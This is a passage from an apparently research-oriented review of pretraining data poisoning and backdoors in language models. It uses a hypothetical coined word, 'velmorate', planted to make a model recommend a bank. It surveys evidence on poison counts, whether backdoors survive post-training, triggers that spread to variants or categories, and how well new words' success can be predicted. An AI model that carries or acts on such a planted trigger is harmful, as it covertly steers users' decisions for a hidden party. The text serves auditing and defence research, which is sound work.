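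"Rare" and "ordinary" also mean different things in different papers. For Kurita and colleagues, a rare word is one that seldom occurs in the training data. Hu and colleagues call a string ordinary if it comes up naturally when people use the model. A path with that company name may well have been uncommon in the clean training text too, in which case few clean examples would have counteracted the planted ones. The experiment therefore does not refute the early argument for rare words, but it suggests that rarity in training is not enough.

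"Velmorate" would have both advantages, because it is absent from clean training text before release, and after release people use it in questions about savings, where naming a bank is a natural answer. That natural fit makes it more like the file paths than the punctuation marks, so the 10.5 percent figure may be too low for it. But the planted command was a fixed string that a model could memorise, while financial advice varies with the question.

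After the first stage of post-training, the largest model produced the payload almost as often for paths it had never seen that contained the company's name (92.0 percent of prompts) as for paths from the poisoned documents (92.2 percent).

Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five runs, with both triggers and with models of up to 4 billion weights, and the payload never appeared after post-training. Even 2,500 documents produced it on at most 1.4 percent of prompts. Each of these settings had only one run, and the payload was harder than gibberish. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one payload, measured before post-training, and is not a general estimate of how many documents a backdoor needs.

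Someone who plants documents on the open web also has to get them into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, show that this can be done through public discussion pages. They also developed a method for estimating how much planted content remains after web crawling and the developer's filtering. A model can learn from far fewer planted documents than were posted.

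### Does the response survive the rest of training?

Post-training barely affected the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted. In the largest model, the rate for the ordinary string was 92.0 percent after training on example answers, 91.3 percent after training on human preferences, and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful commands. The rate for the rare string at the same stages was 13.1, 13.8, and 10.5 percent.

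In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) found that whether a planted response survives chatbot training depends on what the response is. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining text of models with up to 7 billion weights, then trained the models as chatbots. Triggers that made a model produce gibberish or repeat its private instructions still worked after this training, but a trigger that made it comply with harmful requests did not. The gibberish trigger survived even when only 0.001 percent of the text was poisoned.

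Their remaining payload is the closest to the bank. It made models favour one product over another, such as HP printers over Epson printers, or a false comparison, such as California being larger than Texas. This preference also survived post-training, but it had no trigger, so anyone who asked about printers could encounter it. The test was also fairly lenient, because it checked only whether the model gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the planted choice, not whether the model would bring up that choice unprompted. Zhang and colleagues therefore showed that triggers and commercial preferences can each survive post-training, but they did not test a preference that appears only after a trigger.

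Souly and colleagues found more reassuring results. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate to nearly zero. They also simulated safety training for the German-switching models by teaching them to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples brought the rate below 30 percent in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia.

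That training directly opposed the payload. Developers similarly train models to refuse harmful requests, which may explain why Zhang and colleagues' trigger for complying with them did not survive. No developer has an obvious reason to train a model to stop recommending a legitimate bank, so the planted advice may be more likely to survive. Ordinary clean training could still weaken it, as happened in the fine-tuning experiment.

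During clean pretraining, the response faded slowly. In one Pythia experiment, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of further training steps, so each tenfold increase in steps lowered it by a similar amount. In another, three models that started near 100 percent declined at different speeds, depending on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier training. Souly and colleagues do not draw a general rule from these three cases.

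### When the word becomes common

Suppose "velmorate" comes into common use, and two years later the developer trains a successor model on text containing thousands of ordinary uses of the word. Some explain what it means, some complain about it, and others compare many banks. Will the successor still favour the bank named in the planted response?

Souly and colleagues' experiments on fading do not answer this, because their clean text did not contain the trigger. They measured how slowly a model forgets a response that nothing contradicts. Li and colleagues found a more relevant relationship, between a word's frequency and the amount of poison it needs, but they found it in a small classifier. Kurita and colleagues predicted that later uses would overwrite a common trigger, but they used this prediction to justify their choice of words and did not measure the effect separately. The rest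 of the answer has to be inferred.

If the developer trains the successor from scratch, it has to learn the link from text again. Suppose 250 of the planter's documents are still online and pass the filters, alongside 100,000 others that use the word "velmorating". The planter's share of documents using the word has dropped from 100 percent to about 0.25 percent. A model trained on this text should mostly learn the ordinary uses, and the preference for the bank should weaken or disappear. This is consistent with the finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, because the clean text in that case didn't contain the trigger.

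The preference could persist in two ways. If the bank launched the word in an advertising campaign, news reports and customers' posts may also connect the two. The successor might then recommend the bank because of what the public wrote, and the response would no longer be planted in the original sense. The response could also come to depend on a narrower trigger. In the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, clean examples made the response depend on whatever feature only the poisoned examples had. Ordinary uses of "velmorate" might similarly tie the response to a phrase that occurs only in the planter's documents.

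A successor that continues from the old weights starts with the link between the trigger and the planted response. Ordinary uses of the word would weaken that link, presumably faster than text without the word, but how much faster is unknown. Researchers could find out with fairly little compute by pretraining several models of 600 million weights with the same poisoned documents, varying only the number of clean documents that use the trigger, and comparing how often the trigger produces the planted response before and after post-training.

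The audited snapshot does not change in the meantime. Anyone who runs it, including people who downloaded open weights, still gets the original response, no matter how common the word has become.

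## Can a planted response fire on words absent from training?

In nearly every experiment described so far, the poisoned text contained the trigger. A planter who reserves "velmorate" would normally use the word in every poisoned document too. But a developer who searches the training data for odd words could then find it, and the planter would be limited to that one word. A response that fired on words absent from the training data would leave no trigger word for the developer to find, and would let the planter exploit words that other people coin.

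Researchers have planted responses that fire on strings absent from the data used to plant them, but those strings were long random sequences, variants of a trained phrase, or names the model had already learned. A short, incomplete search found no experiment that used a word new to the model.

### A secret prompt that the data does not contain

The clearest case of a trigger absent from training comes from work on tracing datasets. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) considers how a dataset's publisher could test a suspicion that a company trained a model on it. The publisher could hide a secret prompt and its response in the data, then try the prompt on the company's model. But the company could stop its model from repeating training text word for word, so the team looked for a way to teach a model the secret prompt and response without including them in the data.

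Training on a text moves a model's weights in a certain direction. The team calculated the direction in which the secret prompt and response would move the weights, then ran an automated search for other texts that would move them in nearly the same direction. These texts read as nonsense, but a model trained on enough of them learns to link the prompt with the response without having seen either in full.

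The team trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights from scratch, on 5 or 10 billion tokens. Poisoned texts made up less than 0.005 percent of the tokens. For the largest model, that is fewer than 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents that trained models to produce gibberish in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

To test a model, the team gave it the secret prompt and checked whether each token of the response was among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so a model that had not seen the poisoned data would pass for a given token about 0.04 percent of the time. Across four secrets with five-token responses, the largest model passed so often that the probability of doing so by chance was about 1 in 10^55.

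The model had learned more than which tokens tend to occur together. On the 360-million-parameter model, the team also tested a simpler method, using texts that paired single tokens from the prompt with single tokens from the response. At best, its result had about a 1 in 10,000 probability of occurring by chance, compared with 1 in 10^14 for the main method. Putting the secret itself in the data worked better than either method.

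Such tiny probabilities show that the effect is real, but they do not measure how often the attack succeeds, because a token can be among the 20 most likely and still rarely appear in an answer. Bouaziz and colleagues do give examples in which a model writes the secret response after the secret prompt and behaves normally after ordinary text or other random tokens.

"Velmorate" is a very different kind of trigger from the secret prompts, which were 256 random tokens long. The team chose those prompts to be unlike ordinary text so that the rest of the training data would not interfere. "Velmorate" might be three tokens long, and it would appear in questions that share almost all their other words with ordinary questions about savings. The poisoned texts would have to change the model's response to those three tokens in any sentence without changing its other answers about savings. The planted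 response would also have to be sensible advice, whereas the secret responses were one to ten random tokens.

The secret sequence never appears whole in the training data, but the team's printed example of poisoned text repeats pieces of its sequence, including "fulfil" and "Walter". The models were therefore not responding to wholly unseen material. This doesn't rule out a similar response to "velmorate", since that word also consists of ordinary pieces.

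An attacker would also need to know the target model's tokenizer and have enough computing power to train a similar model. Poisoned texts made with a model of one size worked on models of the other two sizes, but all three shared a tokenizer. A standard quality filter marked every poisoned text as low quality, so a developer who used it would have removed them all. The team leaves the effect of post-training to future work.

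The result means that an auditor cannot completely rule out a planted response to a word by searching the training data for it. But someone who can get documents into the data could plant a response much more easily by including the word in them. Experiments have tied several kinds of behaviour to other rare strings, so a planted response to "velmorate" is very plausible if the documents contain it. If they don't, a response to such a short word in ordinary sentences remains speculative.

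### A behaviour stored in one vocabulary entry

A new word can set off a behaviour after a very small change to the model. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added one entry to the vocabulary of a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights and trained only the list of numbers that represents this entry. They wanted to give people new words for controlling and understanding models.

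For each of seven behaviours, such as flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers, they trained the new word on 2,100 examples. Each example asked a question, requested an answer of the new kind, and gave a reply that showed the behaviour. They then measured how far the word moved the model from its normal behaviour towards the behaviour in the training examples:

share of gap closed = (score with the new word − normal score) / (score of training examples − normal score)

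The model normally wrote 42.9 sentences per answer, and the training examples for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98 percent of this gap, reducing answers to about two sentences. The average over the seven behaviours was 92 percent. The weakest result was 36 percent, for a word used to request longer answers.

A new word can therefore trigger a behaviour without any change to the rest of the model, at least when the model is already capable of that behaviour, such as recommending banks.

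Hewitt and colleagues added the new word to the model's vocabulary and trained on it directly, so their experiment does not show that a model can give a planted response to a word absent from its training. When someone types "velmorate" into an ordinary model, the tokenizer splits it into existing tokens, so the input uses no specially trained entry. A person who posts documents on the web cannot add such an entry. The publisher of altered open weights could, but an auditor could find it by comparing the released vocabulary file with the original.

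One side result involves a word that nobody had trained. The team asked the model for synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers, and one suggestion was "lack". Asking the unmodified model for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a separate model, from 37 sentences to 4. The team calls such words machine-only synonyms because people would not see the connection.

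This experiment was informal, and "lack" at least suggests that something is missing. Still, it gives auditors a reason to choose control words carefully. A word that looks unrelated to "velmorate" may be closely related to it inside the model, so a few controls picked by eye could give a misleading baseline.

### Words that share a piece with the trigger

A category trigger can be defined by the form of words, such as all words that begin with "velm". *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* gives the most detailed evidence on how a model extends such a trigger. The experiments used a small model that labels prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack another system. In the poisoned examples, the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" came before hijacking attempts that were labelled harmless. An RFC is a numbered document about how the internet works, often a technical standard.

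After training, the model received hijacking attempts preceded by 42 different phrases. The percentages are the shares of attempts it let through.

| Poisoned examples | Trained phrase | Other RFC citations | Similar citations of other bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25% | 16% | 8% |
| 20 | 53% | 26% | 4% |
| 25 | 100% | 92% | 20% |
| 50 | 100% | 96% | 17% |

With 50 examples, almost any RFC citation triggered the response, including those with numbers absent from the training data. The rate was still 90 percent when the citation left out the section number. But a citation of an ISO or NIST standard with the same structure rarely triggered it, and random rare phrases did so only 3 percent of the time. The model was evidently responding to "RFC" rather than to the general form of a citation. Similarly, Hu and colleagues' agents responded to new file paths that contained the same company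 name.

The carry-over also grew with the strength of the backdoor. With 20 examples, other RFC citations worked about half as often as the trained phrase, and with 50 they worked almost as often. A weak backdoor may therefore be less likely to fire on untrained phrases, as well as less reliable on the trained one.

The planter does not fully control which part of a phrase the model responds to. In a small Llama model planted with the same phrase, the important part was "per". Hijacking attempts got through about 90 percent of the time with phrases that began with "per", and about 5 percent of the time with other phrases. With a different trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the model still responded when some of the words changed, but not when the capitalisation did, and the response did not spread to any other group of test phrases.

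A later word such as "velmorant" could therefore trigger a response planted on "velmorate" and a few similar invented words, if the model learned to respond to a piece they share. If that piece were "vel", the response might also appear with unrelated words that the tokenizer splits to give "vel". All these results come from a task with two possible labels. When a model gives advice about banks, the rest of the question has much more room to affect the answer.

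### When part of a trigger is enough

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fragments more systematically. They trained models from three families, with 270 million to 8 billion weights, to write a fixed hateful sentence whenever the input contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. This trigger was five tokens long. For each number of tokens from zero to five, the team drew 100 random selections from the trigger and measured how often each selection set off the response.

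In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the planted response about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could do so. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more of the trigger's tokens. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. Some models also responded to text similar in meaning to the trigger. The team found no clear relationship between this sensitivity and model size or training method, and concluded that it depends on the particular model.

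These results seem to conflict with those of Souly and colleagues, whose planted response almost stopped firing on lookalike strings after further training on clean text. The training data may explain part of the difference. A model learns to treat a fragment differently from the whole trigger only if its training data also includes that fragment in text with normal answers. A vertical bar may be rare in ordinary requests, but pieces like "mor" and "ate" appear in a great many words, so ordinary text would probably teach a model to answer normally when those pieces appear without the rest of the trigger.

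If so, the separate pieces of "velmorate" are unlikely to set off the response, but close variants that keep most of them might. "Velmorating" and "velmorated" could work even if the planter's documents contained only the basic form. In the RFC experiment, changes in capitalisation and spacing did not weaken the response. A planted response might therefore still fire when the public inflects a new verb, misspells it or settles on another spelling, and an auditor may not need the exact word to trigger it.

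Even so, such variants closely resemble a string in the training data. A planted response can fire on variants of a reserved word, but this would not let a planter exploit an unrelated word that someone else coined.

### Names and phrases with a related meaning

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to benchmark methods that look for triggers. In one group, the trigger was a category of meaning. The poisoned prompts contained phrases such as "President Biden", "POTUS Joe" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden", while the test prompts contained "Joe Biden", which never appeared in that form in the poisoned data.

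In the most relevant tests, the planted response was to comply with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the triggers that worked well, including the unseen name, had success rates of 72 to 82 percent. In a blog post about this work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report rates in the high 90s for the same two models from a scan of many possible triggers.

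But "Joe" and "Biden" both appeared in the training phrases, so the model could have responded to either word without relying on the meaning. The Llama model also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", at rates of up to 97 percent. This is better evidence because those names share no words with the training phrases. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model had extended the trigger to prominent American politicians in general.

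The baseline weakens this result. In scans of Llama 3.1 8B for the same payload, random tokens had a median success rate of 53 percent, so the training seems to have damaged the model's refusals more generally. The two politicians' names still succeeded much more often than a typical random token, and they resembled planted triggers on an internal measure the team uses to screen out chance hits. A comparison with names of equally famous people outside politics would strengthen the conclusion.

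Even if meaning does explain the result, the model had already learned all three names from many pretraining texts that connect Biden, Trump and Obama with one another and with the presidency. The poisoned examples only had to attach a response to this existing group. A model has no such connections for a word coined after its release, such as "velmorate".

A planted response can also fire on an untrained phrase related in meaning to the trained one. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a model with 14 billion weights that learned to give harmful answers after an instruction about ducks. It gave such answers in 17.5 percent of cases with the trained wording and in 23.8 percent with the untrained variation "it quacks like a duck". Both phrases are about ducks, so shared vocabulary may account for some of the effect. Image classifiers with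 backdoors can also respond to visual patterns absent from the training data, as Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) showed in *Lilith*.

Another group of models in *ToxScreen* is closer to the case of the bank, because their trigger was the subject of the conversation rather than an inserted word. The models learned to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever a prompt concerned him. Across six models, 55 to 100 percent of answers to such prompts were negative, compared with at most 3 percent for other prompts. A planter could similarly try to make the bank appear in answers to any question about switching savings accounts.

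Whether "velmorate" would join such a category once people started to use it depends on whether the model can work out what it means. In "Where should I velmorate my savings to get a better rate?", the rest of the sentence makes the meaning clear, so the planted response would probably appear. But it would probably also appear if the user wrote "move" instead, so the new word makes little difference. In "Is velmorating worth it?", the context gives few clues to the meaning, and a trigger based on meaning might not work.

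A new word could matter more if the trigger is a style of writing. Hughes and colleagues also trained models to respond to prompts rewritten in young people's slang, with expressions such as "ngl" and "no cap". Slang gains new words all the time, and a word coined later could help a prompt fit the style even if the model did not know its meaning. An auditor would not expose this response with a plainly worded question but could use existing slang.

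The most useful missing experiment would train a category trigger on words from before a model's cutoff and test it on real words from after the cutoff. Some test words should belong to the category and others should not, and the test sentences should reveal as little as possible about what the words mean. Researchers could run this experiment now, because they already have dated lists of new English and Korean words. Until someone runs it, a response to later words is plausible when the question explains the word or the word contains a piece the trigger was trained on, and uncertain otherwise.

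### Words that the model does not recognise

If a planted response were triggered by a word's unfamiliarity, the word's meaning and spelling would not matter. Models have internal signals that distinguish known names from unknown ones, and Ferrando and colleagues provide the best evidence that training can connect behaviour to these signals.

Strengthening the signal for unknown names made a Gemma 2 model refuse far more often. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write this signal, it declined far fewer questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the signal for known names instead, the model invented facts about a made-up athlete called Wilson Brown. The signals therefore had a causal effect on the model's answers.

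Google's post-training of Gemma 2 included examples that encouraged the model to decline when it lacked the facts, which may have tied refusals to the signal. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) later used these signals in a method for making models forget things, with invented names such as "Jaime Vasquez" as examples of the unknown.

The search found no study that directly tested an unfamiliarity trigger by training a model to give a chosen response to unknown words and then trying it on new ones. The argument that such a trigger could work therefore relies on an imperfect analogy with refusals.

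Training a model to recommend a particular bank when it meets an unknown word might be harder than training it to decline to answer, which is a natural reaction when it has no facts to offer. Post-training could also work against the planted response, even though the developer has no idea that the response exists. If post-training teaches the model to admit that it does not know a word, the same signal that should trigger the bank recommendation would instead lead the model to ask what "velmorate" means.

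A planter also could not be sure what the model had learned. The training examples would presumably contain invented words, and the model might respond to their odd spelling or to pieces they had in common. This is a real concern because the models in the RFC experiments responded to a convenient piece of the trigger rather than the broader pattern the researcher had expected. A model that responded to odd spelling would still respond to "velmorate", but not to a new phrase made of ordinary words.

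A word can be unfamiliar to a model without being new. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compares two ways of estimating the year that a model treats as the present. It reports that estimates based on verb tense came within ten months of the training cutoff. When the models had to name the latest instance of a recurring event, the implied years were scattered and much too early. Instruction-trained models declined to answer 54 percent of these prompts. What a model knows is therefore a poor guide to what is recent, and an obscure old word could set off a trigger based on unfamiliarity as easily as a newly coined one.

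How hard a text is to predict might be a better signal of newness. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes tests in which models trained only on historical text predicted descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The descriptions became harder to predict around the models' cutoff dates and stayed harder afterwards. But this is a pattern across many descriptions, and a single rare word can be hard to predict whatever its age. Predictability is also largely separate from the signal for unknown names, so triggers built on the two would behave differently.

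Researchers could test this route with a harmless response, such as a fixed closing phrase. They would train a model to add the phrase when a question contains an invented word and omit it when the question contains a known one. They would then test the model on other invented words, rare old words, typos and real words coined after the cutoff. If the phrase appeared only with invented words that resembled the training examples, the model would have learned to recognize a type of word form. If it appeared with all the unknown words, including those with ordinary spelling, the model would more likely be responding to unfamiliarity.

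A planted response that fires on words absent from training seems possible, given how refusals work. But it would be hard to hide, because almost any made-up word in a question about savings should trigger it.

### The three routes compared

The last column gives a judgement of how likely each route is to produce the planted response when "velmorate" enters public use.

| Route | Evidence | Missing experiment | Plausibility |
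|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved word | Several studies tied responses to rare strings in the training data. Bouaziz and colleagues did so with absent strings, but these were 256 random tokens long. | A short invented word, absent from the poisoned text, tested in varied questions after post-training | High if enough of the planter's documents contain the word, low if none do |
| Category trigger | Responses spread to unseen RFC citations and, in the models of Hughes and colleagues, to names the models already knew. | Real words from after the cutoff, inside and outside the category, in sentences that reveal little about their meaning | Fairly high if the question explains the word or the word contains a trained piece, otherwise uncertain |
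| Unfamiliarity trigger | Ferrando and colleagues linked refusals to an internal signal for unknown names. The search found no direct test with a planted response. | A harmless response trained on invented words and tested on other unknown words, both old and new | Moderate, with a high risk of discovery |

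## Which new words catch on, and can anyone plan one?

A reserved word has no effect until people type it, but the planter has to choose it before the model's training cutoff. Claude Fable 5.1 came out two to three months after its cutoff. If a similar model's reserved word enters public use eight months after release, the planter must have put it in documents at least ten months before people began using it. Could anyone know that far ahead that a word will catch on?

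### How many coinages survive?

*Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) cites an estimate that English gains about 8,500 words a year, based on more than five million digitised books. At that rate, about 5,700 would enter the language in the eight months between the model's release and the debut of "velmorate". But the estimate covers only words that reached print. Failed coinages leave few traces, so the share of new words that survive is hard to calculate, and none of the main studies of word spread gives a figure.

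The closest figures come from Zhu and Jurgens (2021), in *The structure of online social networks modulates the rate of lexical change*. They tracked about 80,000 internet slang words across 4,420 communities on Reddit, a discussion site divided by topic. By October 2018, 22 of the words (about 0.03 percent), including "lol" and "cuz", had spread to more than 60 percent of the communities, while 23,397 were confined to a single community. Yet roughly 87 percent of the words stayed in use for more than three months in at least one community.

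Both percentages are probably too high for coinages in general. The words came from two slang dictionaries, and the researchers dropped any that appeared fewer than 10 times, so most failures were never counted. But the bank needs only a few thousand savers to use "velmorate", and lasting success in a small community seems to be much more common than general success.

Even words that specialists have collected often stay local. In *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts*, Area, Moreno-Sandoval and Porta-Zamorano (2026) searched newspapers and magazines from the Spanish-speaking world for 466 candidate words, most of them from a database of new Spanish vocabulary. Only 248 appeared at least twice in three or more of the five countries with the most data.

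### What separates words that grow from words that fade

*Making "fetch" happen* (Stewart and Eisenstein, 2018) examines whether a word does better when many different people use it or when it fits into many different sentences. It compares 1,120 informal words that became steadily more common on Reddit with 530 that rose and then declined, using about 1.6 billion comments from June 2013 to May 2016.

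To measure the second, they counted the distinct three-word sequences in which a word appeared. Frequent words naturally appear in more of them, so the measure compares each word with others of similar frequency:

linguistic spread = log(observed contexts) − log(contexts expected at that frequency)

They measured social spread similarly, by comparing the number of people, communities or discussion threads that used a word with the number expected if everyone used it equally often.

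Linguistic spread, the variety of contexts in which a word appears, mattered more than social spread, its use across many communities. In a sample with equal numbers of growing and declining words, the estimated chance of growth was below 40 percent for the tenth of words with the least varied contexts and nearly 70 percent for the tenth with the most. These estimates adjust for frequency and social spread. Wide social spread raised the chance of growth only to about 60 percent. "Kinda", which grew, had a much higher ratio of linguistic spread to frequency in its first months than "sorta", which declined.

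The difference is real, but it would not let a planter predict which word will catch on. In Stewart and Eisenstein's analysis of how much the growing words' frequency changed over a year, linguistic spread accounted for 0.6 percent of the variation and spread among users for 0.3 percent. The word's starting frequency accounted for 10.8 percent, mainly because rare words have more room to grow. Everything else they measured added very little, so almost nine-tenths of the variation remained unexplained. Every word in the comparison had also already become common enough to rank among the site's top 100,000, so the study can't show which words get that far.

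Varied use may even slow a word's spread at first. In *From Utterances to Networks*, Wang, Underwood and Sun (2026) used a language model to find 3,965 slang terms in the comments of 54 Reddit communities, then counted how many people used each term for the first time in the following month. Terms that appeared in more varied comments gained fewer new users, perhaps because newcomers struggled to work out their meaning. The effect faded towards zero as the team looked further ahead, up to 30 months.

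The two results are compatible, partly because the studies measure different things. Stewart and Eisenstein looked at the words immediately around a term, whereas Wang and colleagues compared the meanings of whole comments. A narrow, consistent use may help people learn a word, and flexible grammar may help it last. "Velmorate" would fit both conditions fairly well, since it has one clear meaning and verbs tend to appear in varied sentences. But Wang and colleagues took all their terms from glossaries written by community moderators, so their study, too, covers only words that had already succeeded.

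### Who carries a word, and where it goes

The people who use a new word might be a better guide to whether it catches on than the word itself. Del Tredici and Fernández (2018), in *The Road to Success*, traced 7,962 introductions of slang terms into 20 Reddit forums with about 10 million users in total. They tested an old theory from sociolinguistics that people with loose connections to many groups introduce new words, and close-knit groups then establish them.

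They connected two users if they had commented close together in a discussion, and defined the strength of that connection by how many contacts the two shared:

strength = shared contacts / (A's other contacts + B's other contacts − shared contacts)

The strength of a connection between two users runs from 0, for no shared contacts, to 1, for identical ones. Each user's score was the strength of their strongest connection. The people who introduced new terms were central and active, but most had fairly weak connections. Users with strong connections, who made up 15 to 20 percent of each forum, mattered later, when terms spread. In the Android forum, a term that one of them used in a single month had a 50 percent chance of spreading further in the next six months. If such users kept using it for six consecutive months, the chance was 81 percent. For users with weak connections, the chance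 stayed around 45 percent however long they used the term.

This supports the theory but doesn't prove that close-knit groups cause a word to spread. Users in these groups are a minority, so a term they use every month for half a year is probably already popular. Users with weak connections are far more numerous, so at least one of them may use almost any term in a given month.

Del Tredici and Fernández also tried to predict which terms would succeed within a forum. They scored their predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted successes that were correct with the share of real successes that were predicted. A perfect score is 1. With three months of data, the average score was 0.62, compared with 0.58 for random guesses in the right proportions. It rose to 0.68 with six months of data and to 0.76 with a year or more. The planter has to choose ten months before the first public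 use, when no such data exist.

The community matters as well. Zhu and Jurgens found that slang survived longer in large communities with many connections between members, few isolated clusters and strong links to other communities. Using only community structure, their best model correctly predicted which of two words would disappear first about 72 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues report that terms gained more new users when their current users linked separate parts of a community, and fewer when those users were densely connected locally. The first effect was only just statistically significant. A planter might use these findings to decide where to promote a word, but they don't make its success likely.

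Ananthasubramaniam, Jurgens and Romero (2022), in *Networks and Identity Drive Geographic Properties of the Diffusion of Linguistic Innovation*, simulated the spread of 76 new words among nearly 4 million American Twitter users. Each simulation started with a word's first ten users. When someone's contacts used the word, that person's chance of using it next was proportional to:

match with the word's social identity × stickiness × novelty × weighted share of contacts using it

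The word's social identity came from its early users' location, income, politics and other traits, estimated mostly from where they lived. Contacts with similar traits and stronger connections counted for more. Without new exposure, the chance of using the word fell over time.

Nearly 40 percent of the simulations produced a map at least "broadly similar" to the word's real distribution. Simulations that used only the network or only identity did worse. The network best explained how words spread between cities, and shared identity best explained their spread between rural areas. If well-off city dwellers adopt "velmorate" first, it may therefore spread quickly to other cities and never reach rural savers.

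But the simulation shows where a successful word spreads, not whether a word will succeed. Ananthasubramaniam and colleagues picked the 76 words from 1.2 million entries in an online slang dictionary because they were rare on Twitter before 2013 and frequent afterwards. "Stickiness" stands for whatever makes one word more attractive than another, which a planter would need to know in advance.

### Topics are easier to predict than words

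In *From sunblock to softblock*, Ryskina, Gormley and colleagues (2026) tested two explanations for why new words appear where they do. New words may fill gaps, meanings for which a language has few words, or they may arise in subjects that people discuss more and more. The team tested both explanations on American books and periodicals and on about 260 million English tweets.

They represented each word as a point in a space where words used in similar contexts lie close together. They found where each new word would have been in the space built from older texts, and compared its neighbours with those of an established word of similar meaning, length and frequency. In both collections, the new words had fewer neighbours, which supports the idea of gaps. In published writing, their neighbours had also been growing more common. The evidence for growing subjects was weaker on Twitter, where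 one way of building the space gave the opposite result. The older Twitter data covered only four years, a very short period for measuring a trend.

By these standards, "velmorate" has mixed prospects. No common English verb means moving savings from bank to bank for the best rate, but "switch" and "move" come close, so it fills only a small gap. Demand for a new word might grow if interest rates became a popular subject. The form of "velmorate" is a disadvantage, because most new words reuse familiar material. In published writing, 45 percent of the new words that Ryskina and colleagues examined were compounds such as "laptop", and 29 percent added a prefix or suffix to an existing word. On Twitter, abbreviations, blends and playful spellings were more common. "Velmorate", a made-up root with an ordinary verb ending, would be unusual in either place.

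A planter could reserve a more natural word, but other people would be more likely to coin it too, perhaps before the model's release. Their ordinary uses could then enter the training data and compete with the planted ones. An auditor would also be more likely to try the word.

These findings help a planter more when the trigger is a category of new words than when it is a specific word. For example, it is easier to predict that people will coin words for switching savings accounts than which words they will choose.

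### What word counts can't reveal

An auditor who can't predict the word could still hope to notice it early, when its use starts to rise. Area and colleagues show why a rising count is hard to interpret. In their model, the expected number of times a word appears in a collection of text is:

expected count = amount of text × share of people who use the word × how often they use it × chance that the collection records a use

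The count gives only the product of the last three factors. If 1 percent of writers use "velmorate" ten times per million words, the count is the same as if 10 percent use it once per million words. The first pattern might come from the bank's own marketing staff, while the second might mean the word is catching on. More text of the same kind does not distinguish the two, so someone has to measure one of the factors separately, for example by following the same people over time to see who uses the word.

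Early growth hides something else. The model also has a rate at which people pick up a word, a rate at which they drop it and a measure of contact between communities. While few people use the word, its growth depends on only two combinations of these numbers: the pick-up rate minus the drop rate, and the pick-up rate times the strength of contact. Area and colleagues give an example with two sets of values:

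| | Pick-up rate | Drop rate | Contact between communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.184 | 0.336 | 1.304 |
| Second set | 0.300 | 0.452 | 0.800 |

Over as many as 18 yearly observations, the two curves never differed by more than 0.14 percent. In the second set, people take up the word more readily and also abandon it more readily, but no one could tell this from the counts. A term that depends on the square of the share of users would distinguish the two, but it is tiny while the word is rare and becomes measurable too late for an early warning.

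The team then tested several models of spread on 144 Spanish words by predicting each word's counts in one country from its counts in four others. A simple baseline that assumed a constant rate of use did better on 84 to 94 percent of the words. This suggests that a more elaborate model of spread won't help an auditor who has only counts. It doesn't prove that forecasts from counts must fail, because the test estimated a missing country's past counts rather than future ones.

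The auditor may therefore have to test a word before knowing whether it matters, and delay is expensive. Suppose weekly uses of "velmorate" double every two weeks, and testing starts four weeks after someone notices the word. If N is the number of uses in the week it was noticed, then after t weeks:

weekly uses = N × 2^(t/2)

After four weeks, weekly use has quadrupled. If N is 1,000, people have used the word about 7,200 times during the delay, three times the total from all the weeks before anyone noticed it. With a one-week delay, weekly use would have grown by only about 41 percent. If use doubled every week instead, it would grow sixteenfold during a four-week delay. No word keeps growing like this for long, but during the fast phase many people meet it for the first time and are likely to ask a chatbot what it means.

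### Filling the search results first

The planter described so far waits for the public, but some people prepare a term and then promote it. In their 2019 report *Data Voids*, Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd describe how manipulators exploit searches that return few or no relevant results. In one variety, which they call "strategic new terms", manipulators coin or adopt a term, publish plenty of material using it, and only then try to bring it to a wider audience, often through the news media. People who look the term up find the manipulators' material because hardly anyone else has written about it.

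One of their examples is "crisis actor", which originally meant someone who plays a victim in an emergency drill. Conspiracy theorists used it to claim that the victims of real shootings were performers, and it spread among them after the 2012 attack on Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Journalists who later repeated the term to refute the claim also introduced it to people who had never heard it, some of whom searched for it.

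A planter with a reserved word follows the same order, with text first and publicity later. The difference is in how long the preparation lasts. Once a term becomes news, reporters and critics write about it, and search engines can show their pages, but a snapshot can't learn from them. (A chatbot with a search tool may repeat the manipulators' pages even without a planted response.)

These cases show that a determined group can sometimes make a term famous. They don't show how often such attempts work, because failed ones rarely attract researchers' attention. "Crisis actor" also took years to become widely known, and events outside its promoters' control helped it spread. A planter who needs a word to catch on while a particular snapshot is still in use has much less time. Publicity is also a risk for the planter, because journalists who investigate a term's origin may ask a chatbot about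 it.

### Names with an owner

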